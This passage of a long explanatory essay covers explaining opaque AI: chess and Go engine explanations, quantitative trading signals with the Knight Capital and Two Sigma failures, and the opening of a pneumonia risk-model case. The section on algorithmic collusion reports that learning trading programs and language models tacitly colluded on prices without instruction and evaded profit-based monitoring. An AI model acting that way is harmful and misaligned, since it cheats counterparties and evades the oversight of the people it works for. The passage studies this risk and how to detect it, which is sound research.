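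This last group is used to rule out accidental differences between the first two. "Black has a pawn on d6" may separate the first two groups perfectly, but if it is also true of the boards in the third group, it is unrelated to the advantage. A property's score is its lowest accuracy across the three groups. With eight boards in each group, a property that is right on seven in the first, six in the second and one in the third scores 12.5%.

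Eight current language models scored between 3.1% and 17.3% when asked directly. Fable 5, an Anthropic model from June 2026, scored lowest. One property it proposed required only that White's queen be on d1 and Black's on a5. This property fitted the eight examples but was wrong about every board in the third group.

Press and Golubev's own method, BinProp, has the language model build a stock of general properties of positions before it explains any moves. The model proposes a property, and a program counts how often it holds in 100,000 positions that are good for the player to move and 100,000 that are bad. For example, the player to move is ahead in material in 61.5% of the good positions and 5.5% of the bad ones. The program keeps a property if the two rates differ by more than one percentage point and the property does not largely duplicate one already in the stock. After 100 rounds,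 BinProp explains a particular move by picking the properties that best fit the example boards. With this method, the eight models scored between 17.4% and 29.6%, and Fable 5 scored highest. All eight also improved in Go, but Fable 5 did better in draughts without the method.

These percentages count only the group of cases where an explanation does worst, so they are not the share of all cases it gets right. Tossing a coin for every board would average about 35%, more than any of the models achieved, but would teach a player nothing. The score's usefulness therefore depends on whether it correlates with other signs of a good explanation.

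Press and Golubev report two tests. In the first, they built simple evaluators from sets of ten properties and found that evaluators built from higher-scoring sets agreed more often with Stockfish about which of two continuations was better (a correlation of 0.66). In the second, they asked 15 titled players, most of them FIDE Masters, to choose between pairs of explanations without knowing which method had produced each one. The players preferred BinProp's explanation in 59.9% of 232 choices, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 48.5% to 70.9%, so the result is compatible with no preference. The preference was stronger on questions where the players agreed with one another, but two players who judged the same question agreed only 63% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. Nobody tested whether the explanations helped anyone play better.

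Press and Golubev also scored explanations written with Cui and colleagues' method, which got 2.4%. This is consistent with the success of those descriptions with the students, because they tell a player how to answer particular replies in one position and need not imply any property of future boards. A player preparing a specific opening might well want explanations like Cui and colleagues', while a coach would want the kind that Press and Golubev are looking for.

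### Teaching grandmasters by example

Some ideas may have no name yet. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for ideas that AlphaZero uses and people do not, and taught them without words.

The researchers compared lines of play that AlphaZero's search had chosen with lines it had rejected. At each step of a line, AlphaZero's network has thousands of internal values. The researchers looked for weighted sums that used as few of these values as possible and stayed higher along the chosen line than along the rejected ones. They treated each such sum as a candidate concept.

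To test whether a candidate concept could be taught, the researchers took an early version of AlphaZero that had not yet learned the concept, trained it on example positions, and checked whether it then chose better moves in new examples. This test removed 97.6% of the candidates. They also dropped candidates they could reconstruct as well from grandmasters' games as from AlphaZero's, which removed 27.1% of the rest.

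Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then attempted puzzles based on the remaining concepts. Afterwards they studied AlphaZero's solutions and attempted new puzzles based on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

| Grandmaster | Correct before studying | Correct after studying |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
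| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together, they went from 13 of 52 (25%) to 24 of 51 (47%). Results improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and got worse on two.

Four grandmasters are too few for a general conclusion, and Schut and colleagues call the study a proof of concept. It had no control group of grandmasters who practised without seeing AlphaZero's solutions. Each grandmaster had different concepts and only about four puzzles per concept at each stage, so a few easier puzzles in the second set could account for much of the gain. The grandmasters may also have just learned to look for strange moves. Schut and colleagues consider this less likely in players who search for unobvious ideas all the time, but they cannot rule it out from this experiment.

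The study is still the best evidence here that top players can learn something from an engine's examples. It also shows how hard it is to put the lesson into words. Schut and colleagues describe one concept as using tactics against the opponent's weaknesses to achieve long-term goals, but they say it is unclear what its examples have in common. The grandmaster who studied this concept solved none of four puzzles beforehand and two of four afterward.

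### Explaining a move without describing the engine

One of those puzzles shows how a single move can be usefully explained. White has a bishop to develop, and the grandmaster put it on e3, a natural square. AlphaZero first put it on g5, where Black can attack it by moving a pawn to h6, and then retreated to e3. The detour looks like a wasted move, but several moves later White gives up the queen for a bishop and a knight, and stands better because the pawn on h6 leaves the black king exposed. If the pawn were still on its original square, White would be losing.

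This explains the choice of g5 over e3 using only squares and pieces. It leaves out the numbers in AlphaZero's network and the order in which the search visited the lines, neither of which would help a player at the board. Anyone with another strong engine can check the explanation by moving the pawn back and seeing whether the evaluation drops sharply.

Press and Golubev say that their score does not measure whether an explanation reproduces the engine's internal reasoning. They also applied BinProp to Move 37. Using KataGo, a later Go program, they compared the move with three alternatives and found three properties that held after Move 37 but not after the alternatives. A player can use these properties to see what the move achieved without knowing how AlphaGo chose it in 2016.

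Players mostly need to know why a move is good, which is a different question from why the engine chose it. The engine's maintainers may need the second answer, for instance to find out why it overlooks a short checkmate. An explanation of why a move is good also repeats any mistakes the engine makes. Press and Golubev used Stockfish to label their boards as good or bad, so if Stockfish misjudged a type of position, BinProp would produce a plausible reason for the misjudgement. Chess players can usually ignore this risk because engines are so strong.

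A program that explains its own moves does not necessarily describe how it chose them. In *Language Models That Play Chess and Explain Their Moves*, Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen (2026) connected a small language model to a Leela network. The resulting model, QUEEN, has an estimated Lichess blitz rating of 2697, close to the median grandmaster's 2730 and far above the 2071 of GPT-5.6 Sol, a much larger model. QUEEN writes a paragraph for each move, but it learned the form of these paragraphs from examples that GPT-5.6 Sol wrote. Later training had it combine its own explanations of the positions after its candidate moves. This ties the text to an analysis of the moves' consequences, which is what a player wants, but not necessarily to how the network chose the move.

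Bhaskar and colleagues had language models grade the coherence of the explanations. A good grade is poor evidence that a person would learn from an explanation, given how o3 and the students differed in Cui and colleagues' experiment.

### Engines for weaker partners

Another way to help weaker players is to recommend a different move that they can follow up, even if it is not as strong.

In *Designing Skill-Compatible AI* (2024), Karim Hamade and colleagues built chess engines to play well with weaker partners. They used two forms of team chess in which a strong engine shares a side with a much weaker partner. In one, a coin toss before each turn decides which of them moves. In the other, the strong engine names a type of piece and the partner decides where to move it. In both games, a strong move that needs an exact follow-up is risky because the partner may have to find that follow-up.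 The new engines were weaker than a Leela-style engine in ordinary chess, but teams with the new engines beat teams with the Leela-style engine.

The partners were programs trained to imitate the moves of human amateurs, including their mistakes. The result shows that a stronger engine is not always more useful to a weaker partner, but it doesn't show how much real amateurs would gain. People also get tired, learn during a match and lose confidence after a bad move, and such programs do not imitate these effects.

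A 2026 article in *Nature* generalized from this result and proposed asking whether people can act well on an output rather than whether they understand it. This is practical because researchers can measure how well people act. Cui and colleagues already test this way, and they found descriptions that read fluently but led to bad moves. The proposal also fits what many players want. Someone choosing an opening for a club match is better off with a line they can handle than with one that an engine evaluates as 0.10 better but that leads to positions they will misplay.

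Somebody has to define what acting well means. In team chess the rules define it as winning more games, but which player is doing better still depends on the period considered. A player who always receives moves suited to their present level may score well this month but learn little, while one who struggles with difficult moves may be stronger in a year.

### How professionals have changed

Professional Go players struggled with AlphaGo's moves and changed their play as a result. In May 2017 Ke Jie, the world's top-ranked player, opened a game against AlphaGo with an early stone on a 3-3 point, three lines in from both edges of a corner. Hassabis and Silver (2017), in *AlphaGo's next move*, note that this placement was rare among Go players but a favourite of AlphaGo's. Ke used one of the program's ideas against it little more than a year after it defeated Lee Sedol.

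In 2023, Minkyu Shin and colleagues published an analysis of more than 5.8 million moves that professional Go players made between 1950 and 2021. They used a strong Go program to estimate how much each move raised or lowered the player's chance of winning compared with the program's own choice. Professionals made significantly better decisions after programs had overtaken them. They also played more moves that had not occurred before in the recorded games, and these new moves became associated with better decisions.

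Comparing the years before and after cannot show how players improved. The measure rates moves by a program's standards, so a professional who had memorised a program's openings would do well on it without understanding them. The increase in new moves is consistent with players beginning to explore for themselves, but some of those moves may have come straight from a program.

Anand describes how opening knowledge in chess has become less scarce. When he was young, players who specialised in an opening kept an advantage in it because others found it hard to catch up. He also assumed that any Soviet opponent was better prepared than he was, though he later came to see this as a myth. He recalls a story that the Soviet grandmaster Efim Geller could learn a new opening in about six months, and thinks a player can now do it in six hours, or perhaps two. In Chess.com's *Vishy Anand Interview*,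 he says a computer finds in two seconds some of the ideas that took his team of four one or two weeks in 1995.

Good moves are now so easy to get that knowing them gives a player less of an advantage. According to NDTV's *Deep Understanding Of Data True Differentiator In Modern Chess* (2026), Anand said that players who face 20 or 30 new conclusions a day struggle to make sense of them, and that deep understanding now separates them. He told ChessBase, in *We're flooded with information, the key is making sense of it*, that the best players probably stand out by understanding "a few things really well". This is one champion's opinion, but we would expect it to be true if every professional has the same engine at home and none can use it during a game.

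These changes support a reply to the proposal in *Nature*. Professions revise their own aims, so a test of whether people can act well on an output may judge it by aims that the output ought to change. Go players have always wanted to win, but what to aim for in the opening is a matter of judgement, and their judgement has changed since 2016. An adviser designed in 2015 to suit professionals as they then played would have had good reason to avoid an early stone on the 3-3 point, since the players would not have known how to continue. It would have helped them win games in their existing style, but they would have had to learn about the 3-3 point from somewhere else.

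## Automated trading on signals nobody can explain

A trading firm can let its programs make every trade, so nobody at the firm has to understand an output before the firm acts on it, whereas a chess player who takes one move from an engine still has to play the rest of the game. In quantitative trading, the output is often a signal, a pattern in data that predicts, usually very weakly, how a price will move. The firm's main difficulty is finding out whether a signal works at all, because there is far less evidence from markets than from millions of recorded engine games, and market evidence goes out of date.

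### From data to order

Suppose researchers at a fund notice that shares that fall on unusually low trading volume beat the market the next day slightly more than half the time. They don't know why. Each evening a program collects prices and volumes, picks out the shares that fit the pattern, and gives each a 52% chance of beating the market the next day. A second program turns the 52% into an amount to buy. A third splits the purchase into many small orders, because one large order would push the price up before the fund finished buying. Before any order leaves the firm, final checks should block it if its price or size is out of range or if the firm's total exposure is too high.

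EU rules apply to most of this chain. The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), the EU's markets regulator, explains in its *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026) that trading is algorithmic if a computer determines any parameter of an order, such as its timing, price or quantity, even if a trader approves each order. A program that only points out an opportunity is exempt if the execution is not algorithmic, so the same 52% could fall outside the rules if it appeared on a screen and a trader decided on the order and typed it in.

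A prediction that is right 52% of the time earns very little per trade. If a winning trade gains 1% and a losing trade loses 1%, the average gain is 0.52 × 1% − 0.48 × 1% = 0.04%, or $4 on a position of $10,000. Commissions and the gap between buying and selling prices can easily cost that much. A fund whose predictions really are right 52% of the time can therefore still lose money if it executes its trades poorly.

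### A probability is enough to size a bet

In 1956 John Kelly, a physicist at Bell Labs, worked out how much of their capital a gambler with a small advantage should stake. If the odds are even and the gambler stakes a fraction f, a win multiplies the capital by 1 + f and a loss multiplies it by 1 − f. With a probability p of winning, the average growth per bet, measured in logarithms because gains and losses compound, is:

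g = p ln(1 + f) + (1 − p) ln(1 − f)

Capital grows fastest in the long run when p / (1 + f) = (1 − p) / (1 − f), where p is the chance of winning an even-money bet and f is the fraction of capital staked. This simplifies to f = 2p − 1, so a 52% chance of winning calls for a stake of 4% of capital. If each trade gains or loses 1%, risking 4% of capital requires a position four times the fund's capital, most of it bought with borrowed money.

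The formula uses only the odds and the probability, so two funds with the same 52% probability should stake the same amount even if only one can explain its estimate. But the probability has to be well calibrated, and small errors are expensive. The table shows what would typically happen to each $100 of capital over 1,000 bets, before costs.

| True chance of winning | Staking 4% each time | Staking 2% each time |
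|---|---|---|
| 52% | $223 | $182 |
| 51% | $100 | $122 |
| 50% | $45 | $82 |

Suppose a fund uses the Kelly formula to size even-money bets on a signal it believes is right 52% of the time. If the signal is right only 51% of the time, the fund takes the full risk and gets no growth. A common precaution is to stake half of what the formula recommends. This gives up about a quarter of the growth rate if the 52% estimate is right, and does much less damage if that estimate is too high.

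The simple formula also assumes one bet at a time. If the program flags 100 shares on the same evening, the fund needs to know whether the trades tend to win and lose together. The shares might all have fallen because one large investor was selling, in which case the fund has in effect made one bet. Past data can reveal such a connection, but somebody who knew the cause could allow for it before it led to losses.

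### How weak the evidence for 52% can be

A worthless signal wins half of its even-odds bets in the long run, but over any limited period luck will move its record above or below 50%. The typical size of that deviation, called the standard error, is 0.5 / √n for n independent bets. Researchers commonly want a record at least two standard errors from 50%. A 52% record meets that standard only after 2,500 bets, or about ten years at one bet per trading day, because 2 × 0.5 / √2,500 = 0.02.

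Ten years may still not be enough. A signal with a true rate of 52% would fail this test about half the time, because it is as likely to finish below 52% as above it. With 5,000 bets, it would pass about 80% of the time.

Firms that trade more often can use weaker signals. Gregory Zuckerman's history of the hedge fund firm Renaissance Technologies, *The Man Who Solved the Market* (2019), quotes its former co-chief executive Robert Mercer as saying that the firm's trades were right 50.75% of the time. About 17,800 independent bets are needed to put that rate two standard errors above 50%. A fund making thousands of short trades a day could reach that number fairly quickly, while one that trades once a month would need nearly 1,500 years.

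These figures apply only if the fund tested one signal. If it tests 1,000 worthless signals at the 5% level (roughly two standard errors in either direction), about 50 will pass. About half of those will have won unusually often and the rest will have lost unusually often, but the fund can use the losing ones too by betting against them.

Now suppose that 20 of the 1,000 signals are real, each with a true rate of 52%, and that the fund tests each of the 1,000 on 2,500 bets. About 10 of the real signals will pass, along with about 49 of the 980 worthless ones. Only about one in six of the signals that pass this strict-sounding test is real.

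A fund that simply picks the best-performing signal may do worse. The luckiest of 1,000 worthless signals would typically win about 53.2% of 2,500 bets. For that win rate, Kelly's formula gives a stake of about 6.5% of capital. Because the signal's true win rate is 50%, a fund that staked that much on each bet would typically lose almost 90% of its money over the next 1,000 bets.

### Overfitting

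The usual evidence for a signal is a backtest, which runs a trading rule on past market data. If the result is disappointing, a researcher can try holding each share for two days instead of one, dropping small companies, or leaving out the 2008 crisis. Each variation is another test, though the final report may mention only the last. A rule is overfitted when this process has matched it to chance patterns in the old data that will not happen again.

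Bailey, Borwein and colleagues (2014) calculated in *Pseudo-Mathematics and Financial Charlatanism* that a researcher with five years of data should try no more than about 45 independent variations of a trading strategy. Beyond that, the best variation can be expected to look good even if none has any value.

Quantopian was a website where amateurs wrote and tested trading programs. In *All That Glitters Is Not Gold* (2016), Thomas Wiecki and colleagues at Quantopian compared the backtests of 888 of these programs with their performance on data from after the programs were finished. The most common measure of backtest performance, return relative to risk, explained less than 2.5% of the variation in later performance. The more backtests the programmer had run, the larger the gap between backtest and later performance.

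One remedy is to set aside some data and test the finished rule on them once. This works until somebody changes the rule in response to the result and retests it on the same data. Another remedy is to demand stronger evidence as the number of tests goes up. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% significance threshold by the number of tests, so each of 1,000 signals has to pass at the 0.005% level, or about four standard errors. A signal that is right 52% of the time would need some 10,300 bets to reach that level, or about 41 years of daily trading. Less strict methods accept some false discoveries but control their share of the signals that pass.

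These corrections all require an accurate count of the tests. A firm can record its own, but it cannot know how many other people have searched the same price histories. Harvey, Liu and Zhu (2016), in *… and the Cross-Section of Expected Returns*, counted 316 published factors that supposedly predict share returns, and concluded that a new factor should be about three standard errors from zero instead of two. Their count excludes factors that researchers tested but did not publish.

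### Why a real signal can stop working

Even a genuine pattern may disappear. When enough people and programs buy a share because it fits a pattern, their purchases raise the price and remove the profit. Stockfish's record from last year is good evidence about the same version today because the rules of chess are fixed, but a market changes as its participants respond to one another.

McLean and Pontiff (2016), in *Does Academic Research Destroy Stock Return Predictability?*, tried to separate this effect from overfitting. They followed 97 published predictors of share returns through three periods: the years the original study covered, the years between the end of that data and publication, and the years after publication. Compared with the first period, returns were 26% lower in the second, when few investors could have read the research, and 58% lower in the third. Overfitting explains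 a decline of roughly 26% at most, and much of the further decline probably came from investors trading on the research.

Signals can also fail together. In August 2007, many quantitative funds with similar positions lost heavily within a few days, while the stock market as a whole moved much less. In *What Happened to the Quants in August 2007?*, Khandani and Lo concluded that the losses probably began when one or more large funds sold quickly, which pushed prices against everyone holding the same shares. A backtest could not have shown this danger, because it replays old prices as if trades by the fund and its imitators had no effect on them.

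A fund may take a long time to notice that a signal has stopped working. If the chance of winning drops from 52% to 50%, detecting the change takes about as many bets as finding the signal did. If the fund kept betting the full Kelly stake, it would typically lose 86% of its capital over 2,500 bets. A sensible fund would stop well before then, but it would be acting on weak evidence, so it would sometimes abandon a good signal after a run of bad luck.

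### Trading the pattern or asking for a reason first

Practitioners disagree about whether a good test result is enough to justify trading on a signal they cannot explain. Renaissance is the best-known example of a firm that thought it was. According to Zuckerman, by 1997 more than half of the signals its researchers were finding were ones they could not fully explain. They used these signals if the statistics were strong enough, and ruled out only the most absurd, such as a pattern in shares whose ticker symbols began with the letter A. They also argued that competitors had probably already found the patterns that made sense.

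Arnott, Harvey and Markowitz (2019) take the opposite position in *A Backtesting Protocol in the Era of Machine Learning*. Under their protocol, researchers first check whether a strategy has a sound economic foundation and whether they had the idea before they looked at the data. The second check matters because people are good at inventing reasons afterwards. David Leinweber, a quantitative investor, illustrated the problem in the 1990s by searching international statistics until he found that butter production in Bangladesh closely tracked the American stock market. Few people would try to defend that connection, but they could easily invent explanations for many accidental patterns in company accounts.

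Asking for a reason first means testing fewer worthless signals. In the earlier example, 20 of 1,000 signals were real. If economists could narrow the 1,000 to 100 candidates that included 10 of the real ones, about five real signals and five worthless ones would pass the test, so about half of those that passed would be real instead of one in six. This depends on economists being able to judge in advance which signals are more likely to be real.

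In *Does Peer-Reviewed Research Help Predict Stock Returns?*, Chen, Lopez-Lira and Zimmermann had a computer generate 29,000 ratios from company accounts and keep those that had predicted returns by more than two standard errors. They compared these with predictors from academic journals. In both groups, about half of the predictive power remained after the original sample period. Published predictors that came with an explanation based on risk or economic equilibrium did no better than the computer-generated ones.

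The study measures how well signals last on average, so it does not rule out another advantage of knowing why a signal works, which is that a fund can recognize when to stop using it. Suppose a share tends to rise at the end of the month because a large pension fund always buys then. If the pension fund announces that it will spread its purchases over the month, a trader who knows the cause can drop the signal the same day, while one who knows only the pattern has to wait for losses. This seems to us a better argument for explanations than the claim that explained signals are more likely to be real, though it applies only if the explanation is correct.

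The gap has narrowed between firms that require an economic rationale for a signal and firms that trade without one. Cliff Asness, whose firm AQR long insisted on such a rationale, said in 2025 that it had handed more decisions over to machine learning. Firms can also trade on an unexplained signal but put less money on it and set a tighter limit on its losses.

### Knight Capital

Some of the largest losses in automated trading have had little to do with whether a signal was real. On 1 August 2012, Knight Capital, a broker that handled about a tenth of all trading in listed US shares, lost more than $460 million because of a program that made no predictions. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) reconstructed the events in its order *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013).

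The program, called SMARS, was an execution system. It received a "parent" order from elsewhere in the firm and sent smaller "child" orders to the exchanges until it had filled the parent. SMARS still contained an old function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. Power Peg relied on a counter to stop it when the parent order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the program and did not retest Power Peg. If Power Peg ran again, it would keep sending child orders after the parent order was filled.

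In July 2012 Knight began installing new code on the eight SMARS servers so that it could take part in a new trading programme at the New York Stock Exchange. The code reused the switch that had once turned on Power Peg. A technician missed one server, and nobody checked the work. When the market opened on 1 August, seven servers worked correctly. The eighth, which still had the old code, started Power Peg and kept sending child orders for parent orders that had already been filled.

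In about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders turned into more than 4 million trades. Knight bought about $3.5 billion of shares it did not want and sold short another $3.15 billion. In 37 stocks, its trading made up more than half of the volume while the price moved by over 10%.

Knight had several chances to prevent or limit the damage. Before the market opened, its systems sent staff 97 automatic e-mails containing the words "Power Peg disabled", but these were not designed as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them. The unwanted shares piled up in an account with a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected it to anything that could block an order. Senior staff saw the positions growing on a monitoring screen, but the screen didn't display the limits and lagged when trading was heavy. Knight had no procedure for disconnecting a faulty system from the market. Its technicians tried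 to repair SMARS while it was still trading and removed the new code from the seven servers that were working, which set off Power Peg on those servers too.

Understanding would have helped Knight, but not the kind people want of an opaque signal. Power Peg was ordinary code that a programmer could read, but nobody knew that it was still on the eighth server or that the new switch would start it. A second technician comparing the servers could have found the mistake without knowing what either version of the code did. A check that compared the orders leaving SMARS with those entering it would have caught the problem within seconds, whatever the cause.

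The technicians' repair shows the danger of relying on a diagnosis during an emergency. They acted on a wrong theory about the cause and made things worse. Stopping trading first would not have required knowing the cause. Knight already had automatic shutdowns for certain strategies in one of its trading groups.

Knight had also had a warning in October 2011, when one of its desks mistakenly traded on leftover test data and lost nearly $7.5 million. The firm fixed that system but did not ask whether another might send erroneous orders for some other reason. Knight agreed to pay a $12 million penalty in the first case under a rule that requires brokers to control the risks of their market access (SEC, 2013).

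### Two Sigma

Two Sigma, a large quantitative investment manager, is a closer example of trading on unexplained signals because its models make predictions. In January 2025 the SEC issued an order against two of the group's companies, which settled without admitting or denying the findings. According to the SEC, employees had recognised by March 2019 that some staff could change the settings of live models without approval, but the firm did not properly fix this until August 2023.

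In the meantime, one employee made unauthorised changes to more than a dozen models, which led Two Sigma to make investments it would not otherwise have made. As a result, some of its funds did better by a total of more than $400 million, while other funds and client accounts did worse by about $165 million. The firm repaid the $165 million and agreed to pay $90 million in penalties.

A human expert reading the models' predictions would have had trouble spotting the changes. When a good signal wins 52% of the time, a few hundred trades from an altered model look much like a few hundred from the original. Some of the altered models' results were even better. The fund's record, the main substitute for understanding an opaque model, was therefore a poor way to detect the changes.

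Here too, the remedy did not require understanding what the settings do. If a firm keeps a copy of each model's approved settings, a simple program can compare them with the live settings every night and report any difference. An explanation of the change is useful at the next step, when somebody has to decide whether to approve it. Two Sigma's problem was that an employee could skip that step.

The two cases differ in how quickly the harm built up. Knight was losing about $10 million a minute, so it needed an automatic stop. Two Sigma's managers had years to act on a weakness they had been told about. A limit on daily losses might never have been exceeded there, so the firm needed to control who could change what.

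### What supervisors ask for

Supervisors require firms both to understand or explain a model and to test, limit and stop it. For trading, the second set of requirements is generally firmer.

The main US guidance on understanding models has recently become looser. The standard text for banks had been SR 11-7, which the Federal Reserve issued in 2011. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), a letter of 17 April, replaced it. On the same day, the OCC, which supervises national banks, rescinded its own earlier guidance in *Model Risk Management* (2026).

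Under the Federal Reserve's new *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, a bank should assess whether a model is conceptually sound. This may mean evaluating the theory behind the model, but the regulators accept that for some models, interpretability measures or a comparison with other models may be more practical. A bank could therefore keep an unexplained model if it had other good evidence for it. The guidance also recommends testing on data from outside the original sample and period, comparing predictions with outcomes, and watching for changes in market conditions.

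The guidance is not enforceable in itself, and regulators will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it, though they can still act against unsafe practices. It is aimed mainly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets and leaves out generative AI and AI agents, which the regulators consider too new and fast-changing. It also excludes rule-based software with no statistical, economic or financial theory behind it, so SMARS, the program that lost Knight $460 million, probably would not have counted as a model even if Knight had been a bank.

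The binding rule that Knight broke requires brokers to have controls that block erroneous orders and orders above preset credit or capital limits. The chief executive must certify each year that the controls comply. A broker can meet these requirements without being able to explain any of its trades.

EU law similarly requires trading algorithms to be testable and controllable, as a non-binding ESMA briefing explains. Firms must test a strategy before using it and after any material change. ESMA suggests that retraining a machine-learning component may call for new tests, and warns that many small recalibrations can add up to a large untested change. Systems must also be able to handle twice the highest volume of the previous six months.

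A firm that buys its algorithm from a supplier remains fully responsible for it. ESMA expects the firm to have an "adequate understanding" of the algorithm's design, testing and operation, and to be able to suspend it without the supplier's consent. The ability to suspend the algorithm is easy to check, but there is room for argument about how much understanding is adequate.

The International Organization of Securities Commissions (IOSCO), whose members regulate nearly all of the world's capital markets, published a toolkit for supervising AI on 25 May 2026. Regulation Tomorrow's *IOSCO final report supervisory toolkit for AI use in capital markets* (2026) describes it as practical and non-binding, with questions supervisors can ask firms about governance, suppliers, disclosure and record-keeping. IOSCO treats opacity as raising risk, because staff may find it harder to notice unintended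 behaviour or diagnose its cause, but it does not forbid opaque systems.

The toolkit distinguishes four degrees of human involvement, according to a law firm's summary on Mondaq. A person may use the output as they see fit, approve each action before it happens, have the power to veto actions, or play no part. Kris Nathanail, IOSCO's director for standards development, said in *IOSCO launch AI supervisory toolkit* (2026), an episode of the investment managers' podcast IA talks AI, that supervisors would always expect "a human somewhere in the chain" and a way to shut the system down. Knight had humans in the chain, watching a screen, but at 1,500 trades a second a veto is of little use unless it stops everything at once and the people watching know when to use it. IOSCO also warns that human overseers may rely too much on the system they are supposed to oversee.

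*Managing explanations* (Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues, 2025), from the Financial Stability Institute of the Bank for International Settlements, gives the most detailed argument about explanation. It points out that existing rules treat opaque models as riskier and so apply stricter requirements to them, but those requirements often call for explanations that an opaque model cannot provide. The central bank of the United Arab Emirates takes the strictest position among the authorities reviewed, telling firms that a supplier's model they do not fully understand is not fit for purpose. In a 2024 survey in Britain, half of the firms said that they only partly understood the AI they used.

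Software can produce explanations for opaque models after the fact. One widely used method, SHAP, divides a prediction among the inputs, so it might attribute most of the 52% in the fund's example to low trading volume. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues warn that such explanations can misrepresent the model, change drastically after a small change in the data, or sound plausible while being wrong. Even an accurate explanation would show a trader only why the model gave 52%, not why low volume should predict a rise or whether it will continue to.

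Pérez-Cruz and colleagues therefore propose letting financial firms use a model that falls somewhat short of the standard for explanations if it performs "unambiguously and significantly better" than simpler ones. In return, firms would test its stability often, monitor its outputs, install automatic circuit breakers and be ready to withdraw it quickly. This is sensible where performance is easy to measure. The condition is hard to meet for a trading signal, because it can take many years to distinguish a 52% success rate from 50%. A firm that has tried 1,000 models will also almost always have one that looks significantly better by chance.

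### Algorithms that learn to collude

Limits and stop buttons are designed for programs that lose money or flood the market with orders. They would probably not catch a group of programs that had learned to make steady profits by not competing with one another.

An example shows why this could pay. Suppose two traders know that a share is worth $12 more than its current price. Every 1,000 shares they buy push the price up by $1, and both pay the final price.

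| What the traders do | Shares bought | Rise in price | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both compete | 4,000 each | $8.00 | $16,000 each |
| Both hold back | 3,000 each | $6.00 | $18,000 each |
| One holds back, the other does not | 3,000 and 4,500 | $7.50 | $13,500 and $20,250 |

Both traders do better when both hold back, but either could do even better by not holding back while the other does. Human traders would normally need an agreement to hold back together, and competition law prohibits such agreements. When the two traders hold back, the people selling to them get a worse price, and the market price reflects less of what the traders know.

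Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025), in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, put learning programs into a simulated market. The programs used reinforcement learning, trying different trades and coming to favour those that had earned more. They could not communicate, and nobody had instructed them to cooperate, but they still earned more than traders would have earned by competing.

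The researchers found two ways this happened. In one, when other investors' trading was fairly quiet, a large price move probably meant that a rival had traded aggressively. The programs learned to respond by trading aggressively themselves, which made it unprofitable to be the first to do so. Human cartels punish cheats in a similar way.

The other route came from a flaw in how the programs learned, and it appeared when prices were noisier. If an aggressive trade did badly by chance, a program lowered its estimate of that trade's value and stopped trying it, so the estimate was never corrected. Overestimates from good luck were corrected, because the program kept repeating the trade until its average result fell to the true value. Over time the programs became too cautious. Since they all had the same flaw, they all held back, and all of them profited.

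Studies outside finance have had similar results. In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020), Calvano and colleagues found that simple learning programs setting prices in a simulated market learned to keep them high and to punish price cuts. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer found in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* that language models could do so too, and that small changes in the wording of their instructions affected how high prices went. There is also some evidence from a real market. Assad and colleagues found that where only two German petrol stations competed, margins rose after both had adopted pricing software but not after only one had.

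The evidence on collusion in trading still comes from simulations with a few programs, and in a real market with hundreds of competing firms, each has more reason to stop colluding. Supervisors still take the possibility seriously. Lim, Singh and Stobo (2025) include market collusion among the risks they discuss in *Regulatory Considerations Regarding Accelerated Use of AI in Securities Markets*, a technical note for the International Monetary Fund. In its toolkit, as quoted by Mondaq, IOSCO warns that an AI agent might pursue its goal by "engaging in collusive behaviors with other components or systems".

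A good trading record can be a symptom of collusion. A firm that looked only at profits, losses and limits would conclude that its program was working well and have no reason to look further. Reading the program's internal reasoning might not help either, because it contains no plan to collude, only estimates of which trades are profitable.

Experiments on the program's behaviour are more promising. A firm or regulator could run it in a simulated market, make one rival trade aggressively for a single round, and see whether the program retaliates. That would expose the first kind of collusion but not the second, in which nobody retaliates. To detect the second kind, an investigator would have to know what the same traders would have earned by competing, which can't be observed in a real market.

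## A pneumonia risk model and the dispute over opaque medical AI

A hospital's records show how patients fared with the treatment they received, but not how the same patients would have fared with a different one. In the 1990s, American researchers considered using a neural network on pneumonia patients. It was very good at predicting who would die, but because of this gap in the records, hospitals relying on it could have sent home some of the patients who most needed hospital care. The case is now a standard example in the dispute over opaque medical AI, and both sides can cite it.

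### Predicting deaths from pneumonia

The researchers wanted to identify patients who could safely recover at home. *Predicting dire outcomes of patients with community acquired pneumonia* (Cooper, Abraham and colleagues, 2005) reports that hospital care for pneumonia cost 18 to 28 times as much as home care. Most patients with a mild case would also be more comfortable at home.

In *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality*, Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues (1997) trained eight kinds of model on the records of 9,847 patients and tested them on another 4,352. The patients were in 78 American hospitals in 1987 and 1988, and about 11% of them died there. Each record contained 46 items, such as age, blood pressure, X-ray findings and whether the patient had asthma. For every model, fewer than 1.5% of the 30% of patients with the lowest predicted risk had died.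 The models' error rates were all within one percentage point of each other.

Overall accuracy would have been a poor way to choose among the models. *The Use of Misclassification Costs To Learn Rule-based Decision Support Models* (Ambrosino, Buchanan and colleagues, 1995) applied a program that learns if-then rules to the same records. Its most accurate version classified 89.9% of the test patients correctly, but only by labelling nearly everyone low-risk, including 422 of the 451 who died. The doctors on the project wanted a death rate of no more than about 1% among patients labelled low-risk. A version that met this standard labelled only 34.9% of patients low-risk and classified just 44.6% correctly, because it put so many survivors in the high-risk group.

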